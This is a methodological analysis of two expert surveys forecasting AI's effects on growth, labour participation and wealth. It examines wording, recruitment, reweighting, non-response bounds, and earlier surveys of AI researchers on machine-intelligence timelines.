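Differences in the mix of people within each profession could still explain part of the gap. Only about a third of the EEAI survey's economists work on AI, while Karger and colleagues describe the 68 in LEAP's first three waves as top AI economists, 79% of them professors. If economists who study AI think rapid progress more likely than growth economists do, separating the two groups in the analysis would show that group mix accounts for some of the gap. The researchers could check by comparing the 24 EEAI economists who work on AI with LEAP's 54, but with groups that small, the difference would have to be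 about δ = 0.4 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The mix of AI experts also differs, with 27 from industry and 25 from policy in the EEAI survey, but about three policy researchers for every two industry staff in LEAP's early waves.

### Growth in 2050, where the mix could matter

The two surveys also differ on growth in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of 4.0% among the EEAI survey's experts and 5.0% among LEAP's. A different mix of economists and AI experts could explain this gap, because 5.0% lies between the EEAI medians of 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts.

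The published quartiles allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of experts contributes to the gap, assuming that answers are spread evenly between quartiles. With the EEAI survey's proportions, this method gives a pooled median of about 4.0%, the same as the published figure. With LEAP's proportions, which are 30% economists and 70% AI experts excluding computer scientists, it gives about 4.4%. The mix would account for 0.4 points of the one-point gap. That estimate could be wrong by a few tenths of a point, since the method gives 5.3% for LEAP's own experts and the published figure is 5.0%.

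The rest of the gap comes from differences within professions. LEAP's median economist forecast 4.0%, half a point above EEAI's, and its median AI expert forecast 6.0%, 0.7 points above EEAI's. The EEAI economists' median was also 4.0% before the researchers weighted the answers, so weighting lowered it by as much as the difference between the two groups of economists.

Some of the difference in growth forecasts probably comes from data cleaning. In the EEAI survey, the researchers asked experts to review inconsistent answers, then excluded any forecast that remained outside the range of the same person's forecasts for the three scenarios. This cut the number of experts from 121 to 111 for growth in 2050. The number of LEAP experts stays at 231 for every outcome, so the researchers apparently made no such exclusions there. Before these checks, the median growth forecasts in EEAI's public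 sample were 3.8% up to 2030 and 5.0% in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, the same as in LEAP's public sample. After the exclusions, the EEAI figures fell to 3.5% and 4.5%. Cleaning does not explain the gap between the two groups of superforecasters, whose median for 2045–2049 was 4.5% before the checks and 4.0% after them in EEAI, compared with 3.4% in LEAP.

### Dates, earlier results and wording

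Karger and colleagues suggest that the two panels' probabilities for the rapid scenario could differ because of the samples or the timing. News about AI may have raised expectations over the winter, after many EEAI respondents could have already answered. But LEAP's experts had answered a similar question in June 2025, and according to preliminary results, the average expert then expected 22.3% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In the EEAI survey, which began four months later, the average probability was 14.0% among economists and 16.1% among AI experts. If expectations had been rising steadily, the EEAI figures should have been higher than LEAP's June figure.

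The June question asked for a share of votes, so it is only roughly comparable. Comparing EEAI respondents who answered in October with those who answered in February would test the effect of timing more directly. If the later respondents were no closer to 20%, timing would explain little.

EEAI respondents also saw LEAP's June averages, which were 29.8% of votes for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Anyone who copied those numbers would have narrowed the gap with LEAP. But the EEAI question asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one most experts chose in 2030, and a scenario expected to get 22% of the vote against 48% for another will seldom win. A careful respondent who believed the averages could reasonably have answered well below 22% for rapid progress, moving away from LEAP's answers.

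The median probability of moderate progress was 50% in both surveys, but the EEAI experts had just read that LEAP's average was 47.9%. The two surveys are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if neither panel had known about the other's forecasts.

Wording could produce the whole gap if some of LEAP's members were still predicting votes in February. Suppose 65% of a future panel would choose "rapid" if that scenario won, and 15% would choose it if another scenario won. A forecaster who gives "rapid" a 10% chance of winning should then expect it to receive this share of the vote:

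0.10 × 65% + 0.90 × 15% = 20%

The same forecaster would answer 10% to the EEAI question and 20% to a question about votes.

The spread of the answers somewhat supports this explanation. Predicted vote shares should be less extreme than probabilities, because even someone sure of slow progress expects a few panelists to disagree. For the slow scenario, the upper quartile was much lower in LEAP than in the EEAI survey: 31% against 60% among experts, 34% against 66% among superforecasters, and 35% against 60% among the public. Recruitment seems unlikely to have compressed the answers of three such different groups in the same way.

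Other evidence suggests that the wording did not differ. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP's February answers as probabilities, although their comparison does not reproduce the shortened question. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* described a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 as the first from LEAP's opening wave that the panel had answered again. If that is right, the February scenario question must have differed from the one in June 2025, perhaps because the researchers had adopted the EEAI wording. The numbers in the example also don't quite fit, because with those votes nobody should answer below 15%, but a quarter of LEAP's economists answered 10% or less.

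The two groups answered the same wording under different conditions. LEAP's members had spent months forecasting AI and had answered an earlier version of the question, so some may have kept thinking in terms of votes. Most EEAI respondents were probably new to the question, and their survey was much longer.

### Recruitment, and two possible controls

The two panels may also have attracted different people from the same profession, since one invitation was for a single eight-hour survey and the other was for a year of monthly surveys. An economist who agrees to forecast AI every month probably follows it closely, and may expect more from it. The number of economists answering LEAP's surveys fell from 68 in the first waves to 54 in February, and those who stayed may have been the more interested ones.

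Separating the effect of recruitment from the effects of dates and wording requires a group that recruitment did not affect. The public seems like a good candidate because its median rose only from 19% to 20%. If dates and wording affected everyone equally, they would account for one point of the ten-point gap among economists, and recruitment would account for the other nine.

The public is a poor control, though. Experts are more likely to hear about new AI systems and change their forecasts in response, so a stable public median is weak evidence about the effect of dates on economists. Members of the public may also have relied more on the LEAP averages that the EEAI researchers showed them, which would have raised their EEAI median towards 22% and hidden an effect of wording. The two surveys also recruited their public samples differently, and most of LEAP's public participants had already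 completed long studies for the Institute. These differences in recruitment could have offset an effect of wording.

The median was stable, but the rest of the distribution changed. A quarter of the public sample in the EEAI survey gave the rapid scenario a 5% chance or less, whereas the lower quartile in LEAP was 15%. In the voting example, a person who gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance would expect 17.5% of the vote, and a person who gives it 25% would expect 27.5%. These figures are close to the LEAP public's quartiles of 15% and 29%, but the example predicts a median of 24.5%, well above the actual 20%.

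Superforecasters may be a better control, since the researchers recruited them for both surveys from the same small community. Their median rose from 10% to 15%, and their median for slow progress fell from 40.5% to 26%. If recruitment had no effect on them, the five-point rise would come from differences in dates and wording. Subtracting those five points from the gaps in the other groups would leave a recruitment effect of about five points among economists and about three among AI experts.

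The two controls therefore give estimates of nine and five points for recruitment's effect on economists. I put more weight on the second, but it is based on only 38 superforecasters in one survey and 55 in the other, and their answers tend to be round numbers such as 10% and 15%.

### Forecasts that hardly changed

Most of the economic forecasts were similar despite the doubled probability of rapid progress. The table compares the medians, in percent, for all experts and for economists alone.

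| Forecast | All experts, EEAI | All experts, LEAP | Economists, EEAI | Economists, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 60.0 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
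| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 55.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2030 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2050 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The small difference in forecasts of unconditional growth to 2030, 2.5% against 2.7%, is entirely due to LEAP's inclusion of computer scientists. LEAP's economists and AI experts each had a median of 2.5%, so their combined median must also be 2.5%. The computer scientists had a median of 3.0%, which raised LEAP's overall figure to 2.7%.

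A higher chance of rapid progress has little effect on the unconditional growth forecast. The median EEAI economist forecast growth to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid therefore adds only 0.13 points to expected growth, so two panels can disagree considerably about the chance of rapid progress and still forecast almost the same growth.

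The ranges around the medians changed more. For unconditional growth to 2030, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1.0% and 4.0% in the EEAI survey, and 0.6% and 5.0% in LEAP. The public's range widened more, from 1.0–3.9% to 0.5–5.2%. Because the public's range also changed, differences in the questionnaire or data cleaning are a more natural explanation than differences in how the researchers recruited economists.

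### Which beliefs change the labour forecasts

A panel can attract people who expect rapid AI progress, or people who expect large economic effects if that progress happens. Karger and colleagues split the EEAI respondents twice, first by whether they gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the median respondent did, and then by whether they forecast annual growth of at least 5% up to 2030 in that scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of labour force participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

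| Group | Rapid scenario less likely | Rapid scenario more likely | Growth below 5% | Growth of 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 46.6% |
| AI experts | 53.0% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 50.0% |
| Superforecasters | 50.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| General public | 57.5% | 58.6% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The economists who thought rapid progress more likely expected slightly more people to remain in the labour force, a difference of less than two points. Those who forecast fast growth expected far fewer, a difference of more than eleven points, probably because they imagine AI replacing workers rather than assisting them. Only 15 economists and 10 superforecasters are in the fast-growth columns, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is the same in all four groups.

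Balancing a panel between people who expect fast and slow AI progress would therefore do little to stabilise its labour forecasts. The share who expect fast economic growth matters more. About a quarter of the EEAI economists forecast growth of 5% or more. If half of them had, their average forecast for labour force participation would have been roughly three percentage points lower, assuming each group's average equals its median.

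This helps to explain the LEAP results. At most a quarter of LEAP's economists forecast growth above 4.8% up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, about the same share as in the EEAI survey. The economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 was 55% in both panels, even though LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as EEAI's did. About half of LEAP's computer scientists forecast growth of at least 5%, and their median forecast for participation was 50%, the lowest of any group. Including them probably accounts for much of the difference in participation forecasts between the two expert panels, 55% in the EEAI survey and 52% in LEAP.

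### An experiment to separate the causes

The LEAP researchers could test the effect of wording without recruiting more experts. In a single wave, they could ask a random half of each profession for the probability that each scenario will win the vote, and the other half for the share of votes it will receive. They could also show LEAP's earlier averages to a random half of each of these groups. With 231 experts, each comparison would have about 115 people on either side and an 80% chance of detecting a δ of 0.21. Economists alone would be too few to detect an effect that small, since 27 on each side could reliably detect only a δ of about 0.44 or larger.

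Measuring the effect of recruitment requires new participants. The researchers could list eligible economists and randomly invite half to a single survey and half to a year-long panel, offering the usual fee for each. Both groups would answer the scenario question at the start, before the panel members gained any experience of LEAP, and the wording would again vary at random within each group. Many people would decline, so the two sets of respondents could differ. The experiment should measure that difference, because it results from the kind of commitment the researchers asked for.

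The EEAI survey and LEAP may already have divided one list of experts nearly at random, by accident. When the EEAI researchers invited the most cited authors on AI and the economy, they skipped every third name after the top ten because another project, which they do not name, was inviting those people. If that project was LEAP, comparing the economists from that list would remove differences in whom the researchers chose to invite.

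Everyone in the new experiment should answer within the same few weeks. The researchers could also measure the effect of timing by sending a random third of the invitations four months later. They should choose the exclusions and weights in advance and apply the same ones to every group, since cleaning and weighting shifted some of the existing medians by as much as the difference between the two surveys.

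If economists from both invitations answered about 10% when asked for a probability and 20% when asked for votes, wording would explain the gap. If those who joined the year-long panel gave higher answers under the same wording, recruitment would explain at least part of it. Detecting a δ of 0.3 requires about 58 people in each group. Because every respondent counts towards both comparisons, 116 economists, slightly fewer than the 123 who answered the two surveys, would be enough to test both wording and recruitment. Testing whether wording affects one kind of recruit more than the other would require about four times as many.

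## Low response among economists and what reweighting changed

An experiment like that would still leave out economists who decline both invitations. In the EEAI survey, only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished. Most of the survey's headline figures come from the 69 economists who finished it and passed the final eligibility check. To make this group resemble everyone invited, the researchers gave some economists up to 13 times as much weight as others.

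### Who finished the survey

The recruitment lists allow a rough estimate of each profession's completion rate. Before removing duplicates, the researchers sent 2,209 invitations to company staff and 594 to policy researchers, so at least 2,063 of the 4,866 experts contacted were economists. Ninety economists, or at most 4.4%, finished the EEAI survey, compared with about 1.4% of company staff, 4.5% of policy researchers, and 38 of 54 superforecasters. LEAP enrolled 8.5% of the economists on its extended list.

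The researchers paid the experts by the hour for up to ten hours and offered $500 each to the ten who wrote the best explanations of their forecasts. These terms probably appeal more to junior researchers than to famous professors. The economists who took part had less experience and fewer citations than those in the sampling frame as a whole, and a larger share of them worked in Europe.

| Trait | Participants | Sampling frame |
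|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years' experience | 31% | 15% |
| Over 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Women | 17% | 21% |
| No article in a top-five economics journal | 63% | 44% |
| Over 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Works on AI | 35% | 22% |
| Works on growth and technology | 62% | 67% |
| Well-known economist | 3% | 11% |

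These shares imply that economists who work on AI were about 1.7 times as likely to be in the final sample as those who work on growth, and about six times as likely as the well-known economists. Only two of the well-known economists took part.

The sampling frame may not match the target population exactly. The final check removed 21 of the 90 economists who had finished, mostly people whom an earlier, weaker AI-based filter was meant to catch. If a similar share of the economists who declined were ineligible, and the researchers counted them in the frame's totals, the weights partly adjust the sample towards people the survey was not meant to represent.

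### Raking, step by step

The researchers considered eight traits for raking and used two, experience and continent. They wanted few traits because there were only 69 economists, and they preferred traits that had large discrepancies and did not duplicate each other. They grouped experience into three bands and continents into North America, Europe and everywhere else.

Raking needs the frame's totals for each trait but not the number of people with each combination of traits. The table below shows how it works. The row and column totals for the 69 economists follow the published percentages, and the targets are the frame's percentages applied to 69 people. The nine counts for combinations of traits are invented.

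| Experience | North America | Europe | Elsewhere | Total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 years | 5 | 15 | 1 | 21 | 10.4 |
| 11–20 years | 10 | 18 | 2 | 30 | 19.3 |
| Over 20 years | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 39.3 |
| Total | 24 | 41 | 4 | 69 | |
| Target | 38.0 | 28.3 | 2.8 | | 69 |

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The first step corrects for experience by multiplying the weights in each row by the row's target divided by its total. The multiplier is 0.49 for the least experienced economists, 0.64 for the middle band and 2.19 for the most experienced. The experience totals now match their targets, but North Americans have only 41% of the weight instead of their target of 55%. The second step does the same for the columns, multiplying North Americans' weights by 1.33, Europeans' by 0.78 and the others' by 0.70.

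This fixes the continents and slightly upsets experience, because the most experienced economists in the example are more often North American. They now have 59.7% of the weight instead of 57%. A second pass through both steps brings every total within 0.2 percentage points of its target, and a third removes almost all of the remaining error. The final weights are:

| Experience | North America | Europe | Elsewhere |
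|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 years | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 11–20 years | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Over 20 years | 2.80 | 1.59 | 1.44 |

In every row, a North American counts 1.76 times as much as a European. Raking always produces this pattern because each weight is one factor for experience multiplied by another for continent. It corrects the totals for experience and for continent but leaves the relationship between the two as it was in the sample. If highly experienced North Americans were especially reluctant to reply, beyond what their experience and location separately explain, raking would still give them too little weight.

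The real weights varied more than those in the example. The smallest was 0.0047 of the total and the largest was 0.0609, or about 0.3 and 4.2 times the average.

### What the weights changed

The table gives the median economist's forecasts in percent, before and after raking.

| Forecast | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 3.3 |
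| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| The same, rapid scenario | 58.0 | 55.0 |

Reweighting lowered the figures that it changed. Raking gives more weight to economists with long experience or a post in North America, who seem to expect fewer people in the labour force and less growth from rapid AI progress.

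Karger and colleagues write that reweighting had "minimal effects" on the results. Elsewhere they call the differences small to moderate for growth and moderate to large for participation. They conclude that even the larger differences are well within the uncertainty of the forecasts, by which they mean the range between the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. For participation in 2050, that range is 50% to 65%.

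That range measures how unsure economists are about the future, not how accurately the survey estimates what the median economist expects, which is what matters for weighting. The survey's estimate of that median could be off by six points and still fall inside the range.

It is fairer to compare the shifts with the forecast declines, which reweighting made 75% to 85% larger. Participation stood at 62% in February 2026. The median economist expects it to fall by 2.0 points by 2050 without weights and by 3.7 points with them. Under the rapid scenario, weighting increases the expected fall from 4 points to 7.

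Reweighting also changed how the groups compare. The researchers describe the public as slightly more optimistic than economists about participation. The public's median forecast for 2050 was 60.0%, the same as the economists' median before weighting, so the whole difference for that year comes from the weights.

The survey's best-known number, about 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050, depends on weighted figures too. The researchers subtracted the economists' participation forecast for the rapid scenario (55.0%) from the one for the slow scenario (59.2%). They applied the 4.2-point difference to the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over who count towards the participation rate, got 11 million, and rounded down. A similar calculation, using the unconditional forecast instead of the slow one, shows the effect of weighting. The difference is 3.3 points, or 8.9 million people, with weights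 and 2.0 points, or 5.4 million, without them. In their public summary, Karger and colleagues repeat the 10 million figure and mention the reweighting in one sentence.

"Minor" is a fair description of the changes to the growth forecasts. Reweighting did not change the unconditional forecast, and it lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–2049 by half a percentage point, to 3.5%. That drop is about as large as the survey's margin of error, since the bootstrap interval around the weighted forecast runs from 3.0% to 4.0%. For participation, reweighting did not change the direction of the results, but their size depends heavily on the weights.

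### How many economists the weighted sample is worth

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few people then determine much of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula follows from the variance of a weighted mean. If the answers are independent and each has variance σ², the weighted mean has variance σ²Σw² / (Σw)², the same as the mean of n_eff equally weighted answers. With 69 equal weights, n_eff is 69, and it would fall to 1 if one person had all the weight.

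The smallest and largest weights are enough to find how low the figure could be. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and call the smallest a and the largest b. Every weight w lies between them, so (w − a)(w − b) cannot be positive, and therefore

w² ≤ (a + b)w − ab

Adding this up over all 69 economists gives

Σw² ≤ (a + b) − 69ab = 0.0656 − 0.0197 = 0.0459

The effective sample size is therefore at least 1 / 0.0459, or about 22. It would be that low only if about 12 economists had the largest weight and all the others had the smallest.

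The totals for experience also set an upper limit on the effective sample size. The 18 most experienced economists must have 57% of the weight, the 30 in the middle band 28%, and the other 21 the remaining 15%. Precision is highest when everyone within a band has the same weight, which gives an effective sample size of about 46, compared with 43 in the invented example. So the weighted results are about as precise as an unweighted sample of 22 to 46 economists, before the researchers exclude anyone for inconsistent answers.

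### What the economists disagree about

How far a median would move by chance depends on how much economists disagree, and the survey's variance tables show the extent of that disagreement. Karger and colleagues separate each forecaster's uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. They also divide the variance by scenario, combining slow and moderate progress into one scenario and treating rapid progress as the other.

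Economists can therefore disagree about AI's effects, by expecting different outcomes in the same scenario, or about its pace, by giving the rapid scenario different probabilities. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. The standard deviation between economists is the total standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the sum of the two disagreement shares. Dividing it by the square root of the number of economists gives the standard error of an unweighted mean.

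| Outcome | Total standard deviation (points) | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace | Standard deviation between economists | Standard error of a mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 1.5 | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.2 | 19.4% | 0.3% | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Participation, 2030 | 4.0 | 11.6% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Participation, 2050 | 6.7 | 39.7% | 0.2% | 4.3 | 0.55 |
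| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2030 | 3.7 | 13.8% | 0.5% | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2050 | 6.4 | 19.0% | 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.36 |

In every row, disagreement about effects is many times larger than disagreement about the AI. The researchers present this as evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about the AI and hardly at all about the economics.

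Part of the contrast follows from how the calculation works. The part for disagreement about pace equals

g² × Var(p)

where g is the difference in the expected outcome between the two scenarios and p is each economist's probability of rapid progress. For growth to 2030, g is only about one percentage point. Even if every economist had been certain about which scenario would occur, with 14% sure of rapid progress and the rest sure it would not happen, disagreement about pace would have accounted for just 5.1% of the variance. The result therefore depends on these economists expecting rapid AI progress to add little to growth. In a group that expected it to add 15 points, the same disagreement about pace would produce 225 times as much variance.

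Few people in the sample had such expectations, and the method reduces their influence further. The researchers cap growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme forecasts don't dominate the variance. A forecast of 30% therefore counts the same as one of 10%. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% or more for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. The cap has less effect on the economists' results, since three-quarters of them forecast 4.5% or less. The researchers also set a floor of 45% for participation, and about 14% of the economists' pooled distribution for 2050 in the rapid scenario lies below it.

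Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario has a smaller effect. Two economists may forecast different growth only because one expects slow progress and the other expects moderate progress, and the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so correcting this would probably reclassify one or two percent of the variance. The researchers also acknowledge that respondents may picture rapid progress differently. They think this matters little, because those who departed from the scenario's description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

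### Whether chance could explain the shift in participation

For participation in 2050, the standard error of a mean is about 0.55 points with 60 equally weighted economists, so the 1.7-point shift is about three standard errors. That comparison is only a first approximation, since the weighted and unweighted figures come from the same people. If an economist's weight had nothing to do with their forecast, the difference between a weighted and an unweighted mean would have a standard deviation of

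σ √(1/n_eff − 1/n)

With σ at 4.3 points, this is between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on where the effective sample size falls between its limits.

The published shift is also in a median, which varies about 1.25 times as much as a mean when forecasts follow a bell curve. This raises the shift that chance would typically produce to between 0.5 and 1.0 points, so the 1.7-point shift is between 1.7 and 3.5 times as large as that. Experience and location are probably related to economists' forecasts, but the evidence for this is much stronger with the larger effective sample size than with the smaller one.

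Participation forecasts do not follow a bell curve exactly, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many economists answered 60% and few answered between 58% and 60%, a small change in the weights could move the median by more than a point while barely changing the mean. Publishing weighted and unweighted means next to the medians would show whether this happened.

### What the weights cannot correct

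Raking removes non-response bias only if, among people with the same experience and location, those who replied would make the same forecasts on average as those who did not. That is hard to believe when the survey took eight hours. Few economists with 30 years' experience at American universities would spend a working day forecasting AI's effects, and raking may give one who did the weight of four respondents.

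Interest in AI is the most obvious trait missing from the weights. Suppose half of the invited economists at every experience level on every continent are interested in AI. The interested economists expect growth of 5% in the rapid scenario, the others expect 3%, and the average is 4%. If interested economists are twice as likely to reply, they make up two-thirds of the respondents, whose average is 4.3%. Raking on experience and continent doesn't correct this, because interested economists are overrepresented by the same amount in every combination of the two.

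The researchers recorded whether each economist works on AI, a rough indicator of interest, but left it out of the weights. The imbalance of 35% against 22% would do little harm alone. If economists who work on AI expected one point more growth than the others, the imbalance would raise the unweighted mean by 0.13 points. The bigger risk is that economists in every field replied because AI interests them, which weighting on public career records can't correct. Weighting by type of economist would also have created a problem, since the two well-known economists would have had to represent 11% of the frame, giving each almost four times the average weight.

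The researchers plan to weight the other groups but have not yet done so. Until they do, any comparison between the professions uses weighted forecasts for economists and unweighted forecasts for AI experts, even though company staff had the lowest response rate of any group. If weighting moved the AI experts' median for participation as far as it moved the economists', the gap between the professions could close or double, depending on the direction.

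### Bounds that assume nothing about non-respondents

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what a survey establishes without any assumption about the people who did not reply. Let r be the response rate and F(t) the share of respondents whose forecast is at or below some value t. Among non-respondents, that share could be anything from 0 to 1. The share of everyone invited who would forecast t or less is therefore between

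rF(t) and rF(t) + (1 − r)

The median of everyone invited is the point where this share reaches one half. If every non-respondent would have given a higher forecast than every respondent, the median is where F(t) = 1/(2r). If every non-respondent would have given a lower forecast than every respondent, it is where F(t) = 1 − 1/(2r). The median must lie between these two points in the respondents' distribution.

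With a response rate of 80%, the median of everyone invited is between the respondents' 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. With 60%, it is between their 17th and 83rd percentiles. Below 50%, the responses don't limit the median in either direction, because non-respondents are the majority and the median would be extreme if they all held an extreme view.

The EEAI survey has one group on each side of that threshold. Of the 54 superforecasters contacted, 70% replied, so the median for all 54 lies between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the answers. A quarter of those who replied gave the rapid scenario a 5% chance or less, and a quarter gave it 15% or more. The median for all 54 is therefore between 5% and 15%, even if the other 16 would all have said 0% or all have said 100%. The economists' response rate was below the threshold, so the median for all the economists contacted could be anywhere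 from 0% to 100%.

If answers must fall within a fixed range, worst-case bounds on the mean for everyone invited can be calculated at any response rate, but at 3% they are too wide to be useful. Participation, for example, must be between 0% and 100%. If the respondents' mean were 58.3%, the mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from 1.7% to 98.7%.

The bounds show that a claim about the median economist depends on an assumption about the people who did not reply. The extreme case, in which thousands of economists expect the labour force to vanish, is implausible.

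### How different the non-respondents would have to be

A sensitivity analysis replaces the worst case with a range of plausible cases. The simplest version assumes that non-respondents' forecasts are d points higher than respondents' on average. If r is the response rate, the mean for everyone invited is then the respondents' mean plus (1 − r)d. An analyst can calculate the value of d at which a result no longer holds.

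The table does this for three of the economists' results, using a response rate of 3%. It treats the published medians as means, which is accurate enough if the two groups' forecasts have similarly shaped distributions. The comparison figure for growth is the typical forecast by government agencies and private forecasters. The comparison figure for participation in 2050 comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress. For participation in the rapid scenario, the comparison figure is 60%, because annual participation has not been below that level since the 1960s.

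| Result | Weighted median | Comparison figure | d needed (points) | Shift from raking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 is above other forecasts | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Participation in 2050 is below the official projection | 58.3% | 62.1% | +3.9 | −1.7 |
| Participation in 2050 is below 60% in the rapid scenario | 55.0% | 60.0% | +5.2 | −3.0 |

The shifts from raking help us judge whether such values of d are plausible. For the two participation results to disappear, unmeasured differences between respondents and non-respondents would have to be roughly twice as large as the effect of correcting for experience and location, and in the opposite direction. Differences in the same direction would strengthen both results. The growth result is less secure than the stable 2.5% figure suggests, because it would disappear if non-respondents expected half a percentage point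 less growth than respondents, which is a little under one standard deviation of the economists' forecasts.

Another version varies how likely economists with different views are to complete the survey. The quarter of EEAI economists who expected fast growth in the rapid scenario had a median participation forecast for 2050 more than 11 points below that of the rest. If economists with such high growth forecasts were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, they would be only about 14% of everyone invited, and the average participation forecast for the rapid scenario would be about 1.2 points higher than the survey's. If they were half as likely to complete it, they would be 40% of those invited, and the average would be 1.7 points lower than the survey's.

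### Following up the people who declined

Only answers from non-respondents can show which of these cases is right. The researchers could choose 100 of the economists who declined at random, send them two or three of the original questions and pay them well for ten minutes' work. At $300 each, this would cost $30,000, about a quarter of what the experts' eight-hour surveys cost at $100 an hour. The estimate for everyone invited would be

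r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × follow-up mean

With a 3% response rate, nearly all of the weight goes to the follow-up. Sixty follow-up replies would give the 2050 participation forecast a standard error of about 0.53 points, slightly smaller than the standard error from the original 60 economists, and the result would describe a far larger group.

This works only if most of the chosen economists answer. Müller and Bostrom heard from 3 of the 28 people they followed up, so their follow-up had the same problem as their survey. If 80 of 100 economists replied, the worst-case bounds would become informative again. If their forecasts were as spread out as those of the original respondents, the median for all 100 would be within about 1.4 points of the median reply.

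The researchers would also need to know whether the shorter questionnaire changes people's answers, since people may forecast differently after ten minutes' thought than after eight hours' work. They could test this by sending the short version to one random sample of economists who had not yet been invited, and the full survey to another. If the response to the short version were high, they could compare its results with the follow-up's without confusing the effect of the format with the effect of who replied.

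## Surveys of AI researchers: who was invited and who replied

Surveys of AI researchers have used much shorter questionnaires than the EEAI survey and had higher response rates. Since 2012, several have asked when machines will match or exceed people at all work. The dates researchers gave before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but the surveys are still useful for studying panels because the organisers recorded whom they invited and who replied, and often gave different wordings to random halves of the same group.

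### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely such machines were to lead to an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median date | Average chance of catastrophe |
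|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

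Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the participants knew who was asking, and they replied far more often than the Greek researchers did. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited and 42% of those who replied, while members of the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and 15% of those who replied.

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, which was the earliest of the four. A different mix of these groups could therefore have made the overall median later, 2050 at most, but not earlier. The mean was 2081. Weighting the groups by how many people were invited, instead of how many replied, would move the mean to 2087, a change of about half its standard error. These figures exclude seven people who thought the chance would never reach 50%.

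The mix of groups mattered more for the question about catastrophe. Weighting each group's average by its number of replies gives about 17%, close to the published 18%, while weighting by the number of invitations gives 12%. The reply-weighted figure is higher because both conference groups were more worried than the two groups of mainly technical researchers and were overrepresented among the replies.

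Earlier polls also suggest that the choice of conference can greatly affect the forecasts. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never". At an AGI conference three years later, 21 participants gave AI a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain the whole contrast.

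### Authors at the main conferences

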